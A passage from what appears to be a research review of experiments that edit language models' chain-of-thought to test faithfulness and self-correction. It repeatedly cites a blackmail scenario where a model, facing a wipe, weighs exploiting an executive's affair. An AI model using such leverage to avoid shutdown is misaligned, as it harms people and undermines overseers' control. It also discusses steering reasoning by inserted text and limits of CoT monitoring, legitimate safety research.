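| Resampled | 11.4% | 67.4% | 7.1% | 87.4% | 32.3% | 55.1% |

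In the blackmail scenario, the model ignored off-policy sentences about a quarter of the time, more than twice as often as resampled ones. But it changed its plan after 62 to 65 percent of off-policy sentences, compared with 67 percent of resampled ones. This small difference can't by itself explain why off-policy sentences left the final blackmail rate almost unchanged while resampled ones could eliminate blackmail entirely.

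The model may return to its earlier plan after an off-policy sentence but not after a resampled one. A window of 128 characters, about one or two sentences, is too short to show whether this happens.

Another explanation is that the plans shift in different directions. In one published example, the model notes that only Kyle can start the wipe. The researchers then insert "But wait, is this really the right approach?", and the model turns to exploiting his affair. The label "plan shift" is correct, but the new plan is closer to blackmail. In another example, an inserted question moves the model from Kyle's personal life to a technical solution. If off-policy sentences push the model both toward and away from blackmail, many local changes can average out to no change in the blackmail rate.

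The published table also has no row for unedited chains. Reasoning models often change direction, so some of these shifts would have happened anyway. If the model changes its plan in, say, half of all windows of this length, the off-policy sentences account for only a small share of the shifts.

The reduction of up to 100 percent is the largest of many effects, while the local figures are averages. The outcome results favor resampling overall, but comparing a maximum with averages exaggerates the difference.

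### The opposite result in mathematics

The local pattern reverses on math problems. The model continued as before after 32.3 percent of resampled sentences, the highest share of any source, and after only 9.2 percent of handwritten ones. Handwritten sentences also changed its approach most often. Macar and colleagues suggest that corrections depend less on context in mathematics than in strategic reasoning. A remark such as "I'm not sure about this" makes sense after almost any calculation, because there is always something to check.

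When the researchers scored each response from 0 to 5, resampled sentences still had the highest average effect, at 3.84 compared with 3.49 to 3.59 for the others. The model may have ignored them more often but been affected more when it responded to them. The scores and the three-way labels could also measure different things, since the scores come from how similar the text is before and after the insertion.

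Most of the perturbation experiments in earlier sections used math or exam questions rather than dilemmas about blackmail. The claim that off-policy edits understate the influence of written reasoning is based on two closely related scenarios, and the local results don't carry over to the kind of problem researchers usually test.

### What resampling selects

Resampling has an advantage as a causal method because, once the preceding text is fixed, only chance determines which sentence the model writes next. Comparing outcomes after different next sentences is therefore much like comparing groups in a randomized trial.

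However, the randomization applies to whole sentences, not to the idea the researcher is interested in. In one published example, the resampled and handwritten sentences both express doubt, but about different things. The resampled "However, that's speculative" follows the model's suggestion that Kyle's lover might have his passcode and could interfere with the wipe, so it casts doubt on a specific idea. The handwritten "Actually, I'm not sure about this" follows a statement about who can start the wipe, which leaves little to be unsure about. Other resampled sentences might express doubt and also introduce a new fact. If such a sentence changes the outcome, the effect can't be attributed to the doubt alone.

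The resampled and handwritten sentences may also be inserted at different positions. Resampling can produce a sentence expressing doubt only where the model is likely to write one, and its decision may be easier to change at those points. If positions where resampling yields no suitable sentence are dropped from the resampled group but kept in the handwritten one, resampled text can appear to have a larger effect even if the model responds to both kinds of text in the same way. Researchers could check this by inserting handwritten sentences only at the positions where resampling succeeded.

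Rare content limits resampling more severely, because a natural comparison is hardest to get for the most surprising edits, which are also the ones that most need it. If the model writes a certain kind of sentence with probability *p*, the chance of getting at least one in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If it writes the sentence once in a thousand attempts, the chance of getting one in 100 attempts is less than 10 percent. A capable model almost never writes "5 + 7 = 12" when the problem says 5 and 3, so we can't use resampling to learn what it would do with that error.

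The opposite difficulty arises when the model writes the same step in every continuation, because there are no alternatives to compare. Bachmann and colleagues explain this with a measure they call potential, the probability that the model reaches the right answer from a given part of a chain, which they estimate from 128 continuations. When a step leaves the potential unchanged, the model could reliably have produced that step again by itself. The step may still have been necessary, like a long multiplication that the model can always carry out but can't skip. Importance scores from resampling can also miss such steps, since they measure whether it mattered that the model wrote this sentence rather than another it might have written.

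The method also requires a lot of computation, which Macar and colleagues name as its main limitation. At 100 continuations per sentence, a chain of 50 sentences needs 5,000 continuations.

### Reasoning moved from one context to another

Text from a different context can still have large effects. In Macar and colleagues' experiment with the professor's hint, the transplanted reasoning influenced the model even without the hint, although this text could count as off-policy by their definition.

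The transplanted text was probably not very foreign to the model, though. An earlier post on the experiment, *unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning*, suggests that a hint raises the probability of a typical sentence from perhaps 10 percent to 15 percent, rather than making the model write things it otherwise never would. The researchers hadn't tested this systematically, but they found that the word "Wait" appeared 30 percent less often in chains written with a hint. The transplanted text may therefore have swayed the model partly because it lacked some of the places where the model would normally have stopped to check itself.

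A small replication on a personal website, *Unfaithful CoT transfers across model families, and resistance isn't reasoning*, pasted the same chains into two other models. The full chain raised the share of hinted answers from 29 to 93 percent in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which is from the same family as the original model, and from 31 to 77 percent in Qwen3-1.7B, which is from a different family. These figures overstate the influence of the reasoning itself, because a full chain normally ends by favoring an answer that the model can repeat. The effect is still much larger than the near-zero effect of single sentences from other models in the blackmail scenario, since a model can disregard one sentence of doubt more easily than an argument developed over a whole chain.

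The replication also tested chains that led to the right answer, and the two models followed them about as readily as the hinted ones. Qwen3-1.7B sometimes resisted, but mainly when the chain contradicted the answer it already favored. On seven of the 35 questions common to both tests, it followed the correct chain about 98 percent of the time and the hinted one about 15 percent. Without inserted reasoning, it chose the hinted answer to those questions 1 percent of the time. On six others, it followed the hinted chain and resisted the correct one. Its resistance evidently depended on which answer it already favored, not on detecting bad or foreign reasoning.

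### One altered digit

Models can also follow a result that contradicts the steps leading up to it. In *Process or Result?*, Cui, Hooi and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-R1 to multiply 38,697,082 by 4,133,991, and it correctly answered 159,973,388,714,262. They then changed one digit of the final result, making it 159,973,389,714,262, left the rest of the reasoning intact and showed it to the model again with the question. DeepSeek-R1 worked through the partial sums correctly but wrote the altered total at the last addition.

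A model that has just done the steps correctly would be unlikely to write that total. The inserted number still overrode DeepSeek-R1's calculation, although one might expect the model to ignore or correct it, by the reasoning behind the unfamiliar-text confound.

On word problems with one altered digit, DeepSeek-R1, Kimi k1.5 and Doubao adopted the wrong result every time, o1 did so about a third of the time, and o3-mini never did. DeepSeek-R1 still adopted the wrong result in two thirds of cases when it was warned that its previous thinking might be wrong or told to ignore it.

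These rates come from at most six word problems. For DeepSeek-R1 the number was effectively three, because the model stopped without giving an answer on the others and the researchers excluded those cases. The pure arithmetic tests used one format for addition and one for multiplication. Samples this small can show that the behavior occurs, but not how often.

The setup also differs from a true prefill because Cui and colleagues pasted the altered reasoning into the user's message, under the words "Below is your previous thought". A model may trust a result more when a user supplies it than when it appears in the model's own unfinished reasoning. The pasted chain was complete, and the models seem to have treated the problem as already solved. Their new reasoning was much shorter than before, and in some cases took less than half the time. DeepSeek-R1 had written the reasoning given to the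 other models, so the label "your previous thought" was false for them.

Larger alterations had less influence, and the models found the error more often as the researchers changed more digits. In one case, a model recalculated the total, found a $3,000 difference from the earlier figure and kept its new total. Yee and colleagues also found that models recovered more often from large errors than from small ones. A single wrong digit in a 15-digit number doesn't stand out, so a model that only skims the text can easily miss it. Whether a model follows a sentence may depend more on how odd the sentence looks than on how unlikely it is.

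### Inserted text as a steering method

Developers also insert text to control models, and off-policy text often works well for this purpose. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) reports that instructions placed in a model's reasoning guide the model effectively, whether experts or another model wrote them. The model also attends more to these instructions than to those in the prompt.

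Researchers who compared both kinds of edit for steering got nearly the opposite of Macar and colleagues' result. On five tasks, including stopping DeepSeek R1 from blackmailing, they tested three methods: inserting fixed sentences at random points in the reasoning, replacing telltale phrases with fixed ones, and having the model rewrite its text until the telltale phrase was gone. Random insertion worked best on most tasks. Rewriting, the on-policy method, was ineffective on all five.

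Differences in method help reconcile the two results. In the steering comparison, resampling only removed certain phrases, and a model already heading toward blackmail could express the same intention in other words. Macar and colleagues searched the resampled sentences for one that expressed a doubt or an objection, which gave the model a reason to change course. The inserted text also differed. The steering comparison used direct statements, such as a promise to help with the request, and repeated them on average about every tenth of the chain. Macar and colleagues inserted single, mild sentences such as "But I'm not sure."

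A model can obey an inserted promise to help much as it would obey an instruction from the user. If the insertion changes the answer, this shows that text in the reasoning can control the answer, but not that the model's own sentences controlled it before the edit.

### Edits of equal strength

Handwritten doubts, altered totals and blunt instructions differ in how strongly they argue for a different answer as well as in how natural they are. Le, Kurniawan and Lau (2026), in *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength*, propose to measure the strength of each edit and compare only edits of equal strength. Their scale has four levels:

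| Strength | Effect of the edit on the argument |
|---|---|
| 0 | Keeps the meaning, or doesn't interfere with the reasoning |
| 1 | Might interfere, but leaves the support for each option in place |
| 2 | Clearly weakens, removes or reverses support for an option without favoring another one on the list |
| 3 | Clearly shifts support to another option on the list |

They applied it to an existing set of chains in which a language model had falsified one step at a time and left the others unchanged. In one chain about wearing sandals in snow, the false step is that the snow is warm and sticky. The next step is still that sandals in snow can make your feet cold and wet, so the argument is mostly intact.

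In all four sets of questions, more than half of the edits were at level 0 or 1. For most of the models that wrote the chains, fewer than 10 percent were at level 3. Even a model that follows its reasoning closely would be expected to keep its answer after a weak edit. Experiments that pool all edits can therefore make reasoning seem to have no effect on the answer because the edits were too weak to change it.

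Instead of one overall rate, Le and colleagues calculate a flip rate for each level:

FR(*s*) = (edits of strength *s* that change the answer) / (all edits of strength *s*).

For edits to the chain of thought, the rate was close to zero at level 0 and generally rose as the edits got stronger. The models differed widely at level 3. On questions about sports, the difference between FR(3) and FR(0) was 96 percentage points for Llama-3.2-3B and 23 for Mistral-7B, though these figures are uncertain because few edits were at level 3. Even strong edits to the reasoning often had less effect than strong edits to the question. On ARC-Challenge, Llama-3-8B changed its answer after about 29 percent of the strongest edits to its reasoning and 84 percent of the strongest edits to the question.

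The strength ratings come from Gemini 3 Flash, and for edits to the reasoning they correlated at 0.89 with a human annotator's ratings of 96 examples. Two simpler measures matched the human ratings poorly. Change in meaning, calculated from numerical representations of the text, correlated at −0.06, and change in how surprising the text was correlated at −0.28. Le and colleagues measured surprise with GPT-2, a model from 2019, rather than with the models they were studying, so this is little evidence of how unlikely the edits were for those models. But it suggests that strength and unfamiliarity are separate properties, and that controlling one won't control the other.

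Macar and colleagues varied the source of the inserted sentences but did not measure their strength, while Le and colleagues measured strength but did not compare inserted sentences with ones the model would have written. A cleaner test of the unfamiliar-text confound would insert sentences of equal strength at the same positions, some likely for the model and some unlikely, and check whether the outcomes still differ. The strength ratings would still need careful interpretation, because they measure how much an edit should matter to someone who follows the argument. A model that answers mainly from prior knowledge could be unaffected by a level 3 edit, however natural the sentence was.

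## Comparisons of inserted errors with a model's own errors

Researchers insert errors into a model's reasoning partly to learn what happens after the model makes its own errors, and in particular whether an error made halfway through a problem carries through to the answer. But the two kinds of error usually arise in different circumstances. A model makes its own errors because it assigns the wrong text a high probability, usually on a question that is hard for it, whereas an inserted error often replaces a correct value that the model still rates as more probable.

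### Probable and improbable mistakes

Some made-up probabilities illustrate the difference.

| Text so far | Right value | A wrong value | All other values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 + 3 = | 8 (99.9%) | 12 (0.001%) | 0.099% |
| 47 × 86 = | 4,042 (55%) | 4,032 (30%) | 15% |

Suppose the model doubts a wrong value and redoes the calculation. After an inserted "5 + 3 = 12", it gets 8 almost every time. After its own "47 × 86 = 4,032", it gets the right value only 55 percent of the time, and in 30 percent of cases it repeats the error and seems to confirm it. In practice, it probably repeats the error even more often, because the wrong value is now in the text it works from.

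The choice of steps widens this gap. Let *p* be the probability that the model gets a given step right. An experimenter who damages a randomly chosen correct step will tend to pick one with a high *p*, while natural errors come mostly from steps with a low *p*. If the model redoes the step once, as though for the first time, its chance of getting the right value is

- E[*p*²] / E[*p*] after an inserted error
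- E[*p*(1 − *p*)] / E[1 − *p*] after a natural error

where E is the average over all steps. If nine steps in ten are easy (*p* = 0.99) and one in ten is hard (*p* = 0.5), the model recovers from 96 percent of inserted errors and 57 percent of natural ones. It responds to both in exactly the same way. It recovers less from natural errors only because they occur where it is less reliable.

### Kind, author and turn

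Inserted and natural errors can differ in kind, since a changed digit is a different mistake from a misread question. They can also differ in who wrote them and where they appear. Some experimenters put the inserted error in the model's own turn, while others put it in the user's message. Studies often change several of these factors at once.

An error's authorship matters because different authors make different mistakes on different questions, and a model usually assigns a lower probability to another model's mistakes than to its own. Authorship has no effect apart from these differences, since a model works only from the text in front of it.

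That may be why *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) found that models rate work more leniently when it appears in their own turn, and most leniently when they have just produced it themselves. A model can be lenient without recognizing who wrote the work, and the models that Napa and colleagues tested detected edits about equally well in their own and other models' chains.

### The mistakes models actually make

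Yee and colleagues labeled 200 of GPT-4's own faulty transcripts by hand, 50 from each set of word problems, to check whether the wrong numbers they had inserted were realistic errors. They removed bad questions and any answers that were wrong only in format, which left 74 faulty chains. Seven of these contained a calculation error that GPT-4 then carried forward, like the errors in the experiments. Six more tried to skip steps.

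The researchers reasonably take this as preliminary evidence that the errors they inserted occur naturally. But only seven of GPT-4's 74 faulty chains contained such errors, which is 9.5 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 5 to 18 percent. The rest went wrong in some other way, and the main experiments provide little evidence about how GPT-4 responds to those mistakes.

Changed numbers may become even less representative of models' own errors as models improve. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, collected the errors of three models on 500 of the more complex GSM8K problems. Calculation errors made up 62 percent of GPT-3.5's errors, 37 percent of Claude 3 Haiku's and 22 percent of those made by DeepSeek's chat model, which was the most accurate of the three. The rest were faulty logic or misreadings of the problem.

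These percentages are weak evidence because each model classified its own errors. Haiku recognized only 10 percent of its wrong solutions as wrong, so its account of what went wrong in them isn't very reliable.

When asked to check their work, the models corrected between 17 and 29 percent of their errors, and DeepSeek corrected the smallest share. Li suggests that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors. The selection effect described above would produce the same pattern, since the few problems that a strong model misses are the ones it finds hardest. DeepSeek also made only 30 errors, too few to establish that it corrects a smaller share than the others. Some of those could be mistakes in the answer key, which Yee and colleagues had to filter out of their own sample.

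### The same error in two turns

In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) placed the same error in either the model's own turn or the user's message. In the simplest test, the question is what 1 + 1 equals, and the inserted error is "The answer is 3." In the published example, the model ended its reply there when the error was in its own turn, but explained that the answer was 2 when the error was in the user's message.

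The benchmark has 286 trivial questions of this kind, 1,313 GSM8K problems into which GPT-4.1 inserted a reasoning error, and 448 harder math problems with real errors by other language models. Tsui defines the blind spot as

1 − P(right answer | error in the model's turn) / P(right answer | error in the user's turn).

If a model overcomes 90 percent of the errors in the user's turn and 30 percent in its own, its blind spot is 67 percent. Across 14 open-weight models without reasoning training, the average was 64.5 percent. These are the average rates at which they reached the right answer:

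| Questions | Error in model's turn | Same, followed by "Wait" | Error in user's turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 49.9% | 95.7% | 91.0% |
| GSM8K, errors by GPT-4.1 | 18.3% | 79.6% | 88.1% |
| Harder math, real errors by other models | 20.0% | 50.4% | 62.0% |

Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3 percent on average. The models could therefore have fixed many of the errors they left uncorrected. Two closed models also had the blind spot, at 52.5 percent for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4 percent for Claude Sonnet 4. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, and some corrected slightly more errors in their own turn than in the user's.

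This design isolates one of the three differences, the turn in which the error appears. The error has the same wording and author in both versions, and the model being tested wasn't meant to be the author in either. Tsui therefore limits his claims to conversational role. But changing the role changes both whose message contains the error and whether the model begins a new reply. In a new reply, the model may solve the problem again from the start, as Jia and Mu feared, without examining the error. When the error is in its own turn, the model can stop after "The answer is 3" because the reply looks finished.

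Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. In most of the ordinary training sets he examined, the typical example contains no words such as "Wait" or "However", while the typical example in one set of reasoning traces contains 170 of them. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 reasoning traces reduced its blind spot by 76 percent.

He also found a direction in the model's internal activity that distinguishes the two turns. Shifting Llama-3.1-8B along it, toward the state produced by an error in the user's turn, raised the model's success on the GSM8K errors from 1.9 to 25.8 percent. A random shift of the same size had no effect. "Wait" barely moved the model in this direction, so it must work in some other way.

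### When the error is the model's own

Tsui used inserted errors because a model that fails to correct its own mistake may not know the right answer, and he wanted to study errors that the model was able to fix. This makes sense for his purpose but, as he acknowledges, it means that the 64.5 percent figure doesn't estimate how often models overlook their own mistakes.

As a check, he took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and put them in the user's turn. The models then reached the right answer in 4.3 to 10.8 percent of cases. His results for two of these models allow a comparison with errors from other sources, all shown in the user's turn:

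| Source of the error | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, on GSM8K problems | 89.5% | 65.2% |
| Other models' real errors, on harder math | 57.6% | 18.1% |
| The model's own errors, on a range of math problems | 6.4% | 9.9% |
| The same, without the two hardest problem sets | 12.5% | 12.4% |

When the errors were placed in the same turn, both models overcame far fewer of their own errors than of GPT-4.1's. Problem difficulty explains part of this gap, since Llama also did badly on other models' errors when the problems were harder. But by definition, a model's own errors come from problems it got wrong at least once, so the comparison can't show whether the model fails to overcome them because it wrote them or because it lacks the knowledge to solve the problems.

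Tsui treats the 4.3 to 10.8 percent as a lower bound on the share of errors that a model knew enough to catch. Some of these successes could be luckier second attempts. To check this, he would need to ask the models the same questions again without showing the wrong solution and see how often they get them right.

### A theory of growing errors

Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, offer a mathematical explanation of the blind spot. They treat an error as a disturbance in the model's internal state. A matrix *J*ₜ describes how the disturbance carries over from each step of writing to the next, and the product of these matrices is an operator *F* for the whole text. The spectral radius of *F*, ρ, is the size of its largest eigenvalue. A disturbance dies out under repeated application of *F* if ρ is below 1, and can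 persist or grow otherwise. They claim that the blind spot arises exactly when ρ ≥ 1, because the model's own error then becomes built into its later predictions.

Under this theory, the model's own error is an internal disturbance and the user's error is text in the prompt. In Tsui's benchmark, both errors are text, and the model processes them with the same network. The theory therefore relies on a difference that is absent from the experiment it is meant to explain.

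Petrova and Vejsiu's explanation of "Wait" also fails. In their theory, a correction word works if its strength exceeds (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ). When ρ ≥ 1, this threshold is zero or negative, so any word should work, and they call the threshold vacuous there. They reproduce the effect of "Wait" by setting ρ to 0.95, but under their theory there is no blind spot to remove at that value. In their proof, they also derive that the strength must be below the threshold, then conclude that it must be above it.

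They report ρ above 1 for two ordinary models with large blind spots and below 1 for two reasoning models with small ones. Reasoning models differ from ordinary ones in many other ways, including their training data. Tsui points to the training data as an explanation, and he tested this by changing the data.

### Errors copied from the model's own

Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) came closer to holding the kind of error constant. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, they tried to teach models to correct themselves without reinforcement learning. They used three small models (1 to 1.5 billion parameters) and two tasks, multiplying four-digit numbers and solving four-by-four Sudokus.

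The researchers first trained models on correct solutions and studied the mistakes these models still made. For multiplication, they wrote a program that imitated those mistakes, such as a missed carry, a wrong digit or a slightly wrong total. They used a separate model to tune how often each type appeared. In the new training data, a fifth of the solutions contained one to four of these errors. Each error was followed by the sentence "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct step. The training taught the models to write the admission and the correction, but not the error.

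To check whether the program's errors matched the models' own, the researchers took 100 faulty multiplication chains from each model, cut them just before the first error and had the program generate 10,000 wrong steps at that point. The model's exact error appeared among them 95 to 99 percent of the time. One appearance in 10,000 is a lenient standard, but in 70 percent of the chains from Qwen2.5-Math, the program gave the model's exact error a probability above 15 percent.

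The training improved accuracy on multiplication by less than five percentage points. On Sudoku, it added roughly ten points for two of the models and nothing for Gemma. The researchers then cut chains off right after an error and let the trained models continue. Gemma recognized 83 percent of the synthetic multiplication errors but only 20 percent of the natural ones. Qwen recognized 78 percent of natural multiplication errors but corrected only 40 percent, compared with 99 percent of synthetic ones. On Sudoku, Qwen recognized 94 percent of synthetic errors and 8 percent of natural ones, though the researchers do not report checking how well the two kinds of Sudoku errors matched.

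When a model flagged a mistake without fixing it, it almost always repeated the wrong step. The 47 × 86 example would lead us to expect this if 4,032 were the model's most probable answer. A program can copy the error, but when it inserts the copy at a randomly chosen step, the model can usually produce the right value there. Wu and colleagues likewise think the mismatch arises because natural errors depend on their context. They had also suspected that checking a multiplication is as hard as doing it, but the method still had limited success on Sudoku, where checking a move is easy.

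This comparison is the best evidence that matching the kind of error isn't enough, since both kinds appeared in the model's own turn. It has two limitations as evidence about perturbation experiments. The "natural" errors came from a sibling model that had the same starting point but was trained only on correct solutions. The tested models had also trained on synthetic errors, which explains some of the gap, so a model without that training might show a smaller one.

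Using a language model to write the inserted errors may make them less like the tested model's own errors. When Wu and colleagues tried this, the model often wrote that it was making a mistake, or wrote an implausible one. The mistakes that a model wrote for Lanham and colleagues in 2023 may have had similar problems.

### The text around the error

Whether a model overcomes an error also depends on which model wrote the text around it. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025), seven models each wrote the first 100 tokens of a solution. Llama 3.1 405B then put an error into each opening, and the original model finished the solution. In a second version, all seven models continued from openings that another model had written, again with errors inserted by Llama. The two versions therefore differ in which model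 wrote the surrounding text.

Most of the models solved about as many problems from the other model's damaged openings as from their own. DeepSeek-R1 solved 89.3 percent of GSM8K problems from its own and 87.0 percent from the other model's. But QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model, solved 66.4 percent from its own and only 24.0 percent from the other model's. Silver and colleagues found that QwQ started its usual self-checking only when the opening was in a suitable style. QwQ's own openings may also have contained less progress on the problem, which would leave more room to recover.

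*SCOPE* (2026) reports a related effect in a 7-billion-parameter model that continued faulty chains written by a smaller model. Chains to which the larger model assigned very low probability disrupted its reasoning and made recovery harder. Problem difficulty could explain part of this effect if the least probable chains came from the hardest problems.

### Which way the bias runs

When a model is still sure of the right value, inserted errors understate how much it depends on its chain of thought, because it corrects or bypasses a mistake that it might have followed on a harder step. Silver and colleagues warn that the errors inserted in their own experiment may have made recovery artificially easy. Putting the damaged reasoning in the user's message can add to the bias, at least for models that correct errors much more readily there than in their own output.

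Studies of natural errors find lower recovery from them than from inserted ones. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) examined unedited chains in which a failure had occurred. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, reasoning models still reached the right answer in 40.8 percent of these chains and ordinary models in 17.8 percent. In Silver and colleagues' experiment, DeepSeek-R1 solved 90.0 percent of the same set from its own damaged openings. The two studies used different models and definitions of an error, so the size of the gap means little.

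However, low recovery from natural errors can also make a model's answer seem more dependent on its written reasoning than it is. If a model misunderstands a question, the misunderstanding may cause both a false step and a wrong answer, so the answer would have been wrong even if the step had been correct. Researchers can test this by replacing the false step with the correct one. If the model still gives the same wrong answer, the false step reflected the misunderstanding but didn't cause the wrong answer.

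Inserted errors overstate dependence when they disrupt the model in ways that its own mistakes wouldn't. If inserted text switches off a model's self-checking, as seems to have happened with QwQ, the model looks more dependent on each step than it normally is. The same can happen when an inserted sentence states a final answer and causes the model to stop reasoning. An experiment can overstate dependence in some cases and understate it in others, so its overall rate of changed answers could be higher or lower than the rate for natural errors.

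### A fairer comparison

A fair comparison would always place the same kind of mistake in the model's own unfinished reasoning and vary how probable the mistake is for that model. Silver and colleagues suggest choosing wrong continuations that the model assigns a high probability. This requires running the model oneself, because many commercial services don't provide these probabilities.

In the multiplication example, a researcher could resample the step and keep some chains with 4,042 and some with 4,032. Both are text that the model writes by itself. If *h* is everything before the step, the effect of the slip is

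P(wrong final answer | *h*, 4,032) − P(wrong final answer | *h*, 4,042).

The researcher could then insert equally small slips at steps where the model is almost certain of the right value, and calculate the same difference. If the effect is much larger at the uncertain steps, ordinary insertion experiments understate how much the model's own slips matter. The final answer also depends more on some steps than on others, so the comparison would need many steps of similar importance.

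Uncertain steps may be rare on easy problems. *Mycelium* (2026), which reviews ways of detecting false statements by language models, describes a useful compromise called semi-natural data. Researchers choose conditions that make failure more likely, such as questions that tend to cause errors, but let the model make the mistake itself. The review also warns that results on synthetic errors may not hold for natural ones.

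*Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) did something close to half of this comparison. It took failed chains that Qwen3-4B had written on problems from the 2026 AIME, cut each at ten evenly spaced points, and generated 16 new continuations from every cut. In the published examples, the model often succeeded from the early cuts, but its success rate then fell sharply and stayed low. Later cuts differed from earlier ones only in including more of the model's own text, so something the model wrote in these chains lowered its chance of a right answer, and it rarely recovered. The other half of the comparison would insert a mistake of the same kind before the drop and test whether the model recovers from it more easily than from its own.

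## The causal logic of an answer that does not change

Suppose an experimenter has avoided all the problems described so far. The inserted text is a strong argument for a different answer, and the model could plausibly have written it, but the model's answer still doesn't change. The model may not have used its written reasoning, or it may have used the reasoning while also having another way to reach the same answer. Philosophers of causation have studied such cases for more than fifty years, and their distinctions help show which experiments can separate the two explanations.

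### Two rocks and a bottle

In 1973 the philosopher David Lewis proposed that one event causally depends on another if it wouldn't have happened without it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) explains that he later extended this to events that involve chance, so that an effect depends on a cause if its chance would have been much lower without the cause. This version suits language models, which choose tokens partly at random. Perturbation experiments test whether the answer depends on the chain-of-thought text in this way.

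But an event can cause another even when the second doesn't depend on the first. Hall's *Two Concepts of Causation* gives a well-known example. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. Her throw broke the bottle, even though Billy's rock would have broken it a moment later if she hadn't thrown. Philosophers call this preemption. If both rocks hit at the same moment and either would have been enough, they call it overdetermination.

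Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, describes the preemption case with equations. The variables ST and BT stand for Suzy and Billy throwing, SH and BH for their rocks hitting the bottle, and BS for the bottle shattering. Each is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

- SH = ST
- BH = BT and not SH
- BS = SH or BH

If we set ST to 0, then SH becomes 0, BH becomes 1, and the bottle still shatters. To show that Suzy's throw was the cause, Halpern removes it while holding BH at its actual value of 0. The bottle then stays intact. Removing Billy's throw while holding SH at its actual value of 1 makes no difference, so his throw wasn't a cause.

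Holding the other rock at its actual value doesn't help with overdetermination, because both rocks hit. Halpern and Pearl (2005), in *Causes and Explanations*, discuss two arsonists who drop matches in a dry forest, where either match alone would burn the whole forest down. The fire depends on one match only if we suppose, contrary to fact, that the other was never lit. Under Halpern's later definition, the two matches together are the cause. On either account, removing one match at a time doesn't reveal what caused the fire.

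### Four structures behind one answer

Suppose a model writes out some reasoning about 47 × 86 and answers 4,042. At least four causal structures could have produced that answer:

- Idle text: the model works out 4,042 internally from the question, and the text plays no part.
- A single chain: the model writes 47 × 80 = 3,760 and 47 × 6 = 282, adds the two, and can't get the answer without every step.
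- Two routes in the text: the model also writes 50 × 86 = 4,300 and 3 × 86 = 258, and subtracts. Either calculation is enough to give it the answer.
- One route with a backup: the model takes its answer from a calculation in the text, but it would work the answer out from the question if that calculation were missing or looked wrong. This is re-derivation.

Two routes in the text correspond to overdetermination, and a backup corresponds to preemption.

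The table below shows the predicted result for each structure if the model has to answer immediately after the edit. Removing a step also means removing any later text that contains its result, since the model could otherwise read the result there. If the text contains only one calculation, "both calculations" means that one. An inserted error changes one step and everything that follows from it in the same calculation.

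| Structure | Remove one step | Remove both calculations | Remove all the text | Insert an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle text | Same answer | Same answer | Same answer | Same answer |
| Single chain | Answer changes | Answer changes | Answer changes | Answer changes |
| Two routes in the text | Same answer | Answer changes | Answer changes | Could go either way, because the two totals conflict |
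| One route with a backup | Same answer | Same answer | Same answer | Answer changes unless the error triggers the backup |

Removing one step leaves the answer the same in three of the four structures, so it can't distinguish an idle text from one with two routes. Removing both calculations can distinguish them. But no removal, even of the whole text, can distinguish an idle text from one with a backup, because the removal triggers the backup.

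An inserted error is more likely to separate these two, because the text still looks complete and the model may take the wrong total from it without checking. Lewis's later theory of causation as influence is similar in that it depends on whether small changes to the cause would have changed the effect. A lighter rock from Suzy would have shattered the bottle a little differently, while a lighter rock from Billy would have made no difference.

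Hall shows how this test can fail. Suppose Suzy throws a rock at a bottle, and Billy throws a "Smart Rock" with a computer and a propulsion system. If Suzy's throw deviates at all, the Smart Rock makes the bottle shatter in exactly the same way. Changing Suzy's throw therefore makes no difference to the outcome, even though her rock is the one that breaks the bottle. Similarly, a model that catches and corrects every inserted error would appear not to depend on its text, even if it used that text to reach its answer.

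A changed answer isn't conclusive either. In the unedited run, the model's internal calculation and its text may both have given 4,042. The experimenter's edit made the two differ, and the model's answer followed the text. This shows that the text can determine the answer, but not that it did so in the unedited run.

Hiding the question, as Phan and colleagues did, could disable the backup, but it doesn't satisfy Halpern's method, which requires holding the backup at the value it actually had. The experimenter doesn't know that value. If the model wasn't using the text, it calculated the answer from the question, and hiding the question removes that calculation. The model might then use the text as a backup, reading the answer from text it had previously ignored.

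### Using the text and needing it

Hall argues that "cause" covers two relations, dependence and production. Suzy's throw produced the shattering, but the shattering didn't depend on it. For a chain of thought, dependence means that the model needs its text, and production means that it uses the text on a particular run. A model with a backup uses the text without needing it. With a single chain or two routes, the model both uses and needs the text, although with two routes it doesn't need any one step.

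Deleting one step tests whether the model needed that step given the rest of the text, and deleting a group of steps tests whether it needed something in the group. Removing all the text and asking for an immediate answer tests whether the model needed to write anything at all. Inserting an error comes closer to testing whether the model used a step, especially when the new answer is exactly the one the error implies, but the experimenter still has to infer what happened in the unedited run.

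Averages over many runs can't settle what happened in any one of them. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, make this point about facts in a prompt, but the same calculation works for written reasoning. Let *p*₁ be the probability of the original answer with the text and *p*₀ the probability without it. If *p*₁ is larger, the excess fraction, a measure from epidemiology, is

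*R* = (*p*₁ − *p*₀) / *p*₁.

If a model gives the answer 90 percent of the time with its text and 63 percent without it, *R* is 0.3. The text then influenced at least 30 percent of the original answers. The true share could be much higher, because the model may also have used the text in runs where it would have given the same answer without it. The experiment can't identify which runs make up the 30 percent.

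This lower bound assumes that removing the text only takes away its help. If the gap also disrupts the model's processing, *p*₀ is too low and *R* overstates the text's influence.

### Edits that create new work

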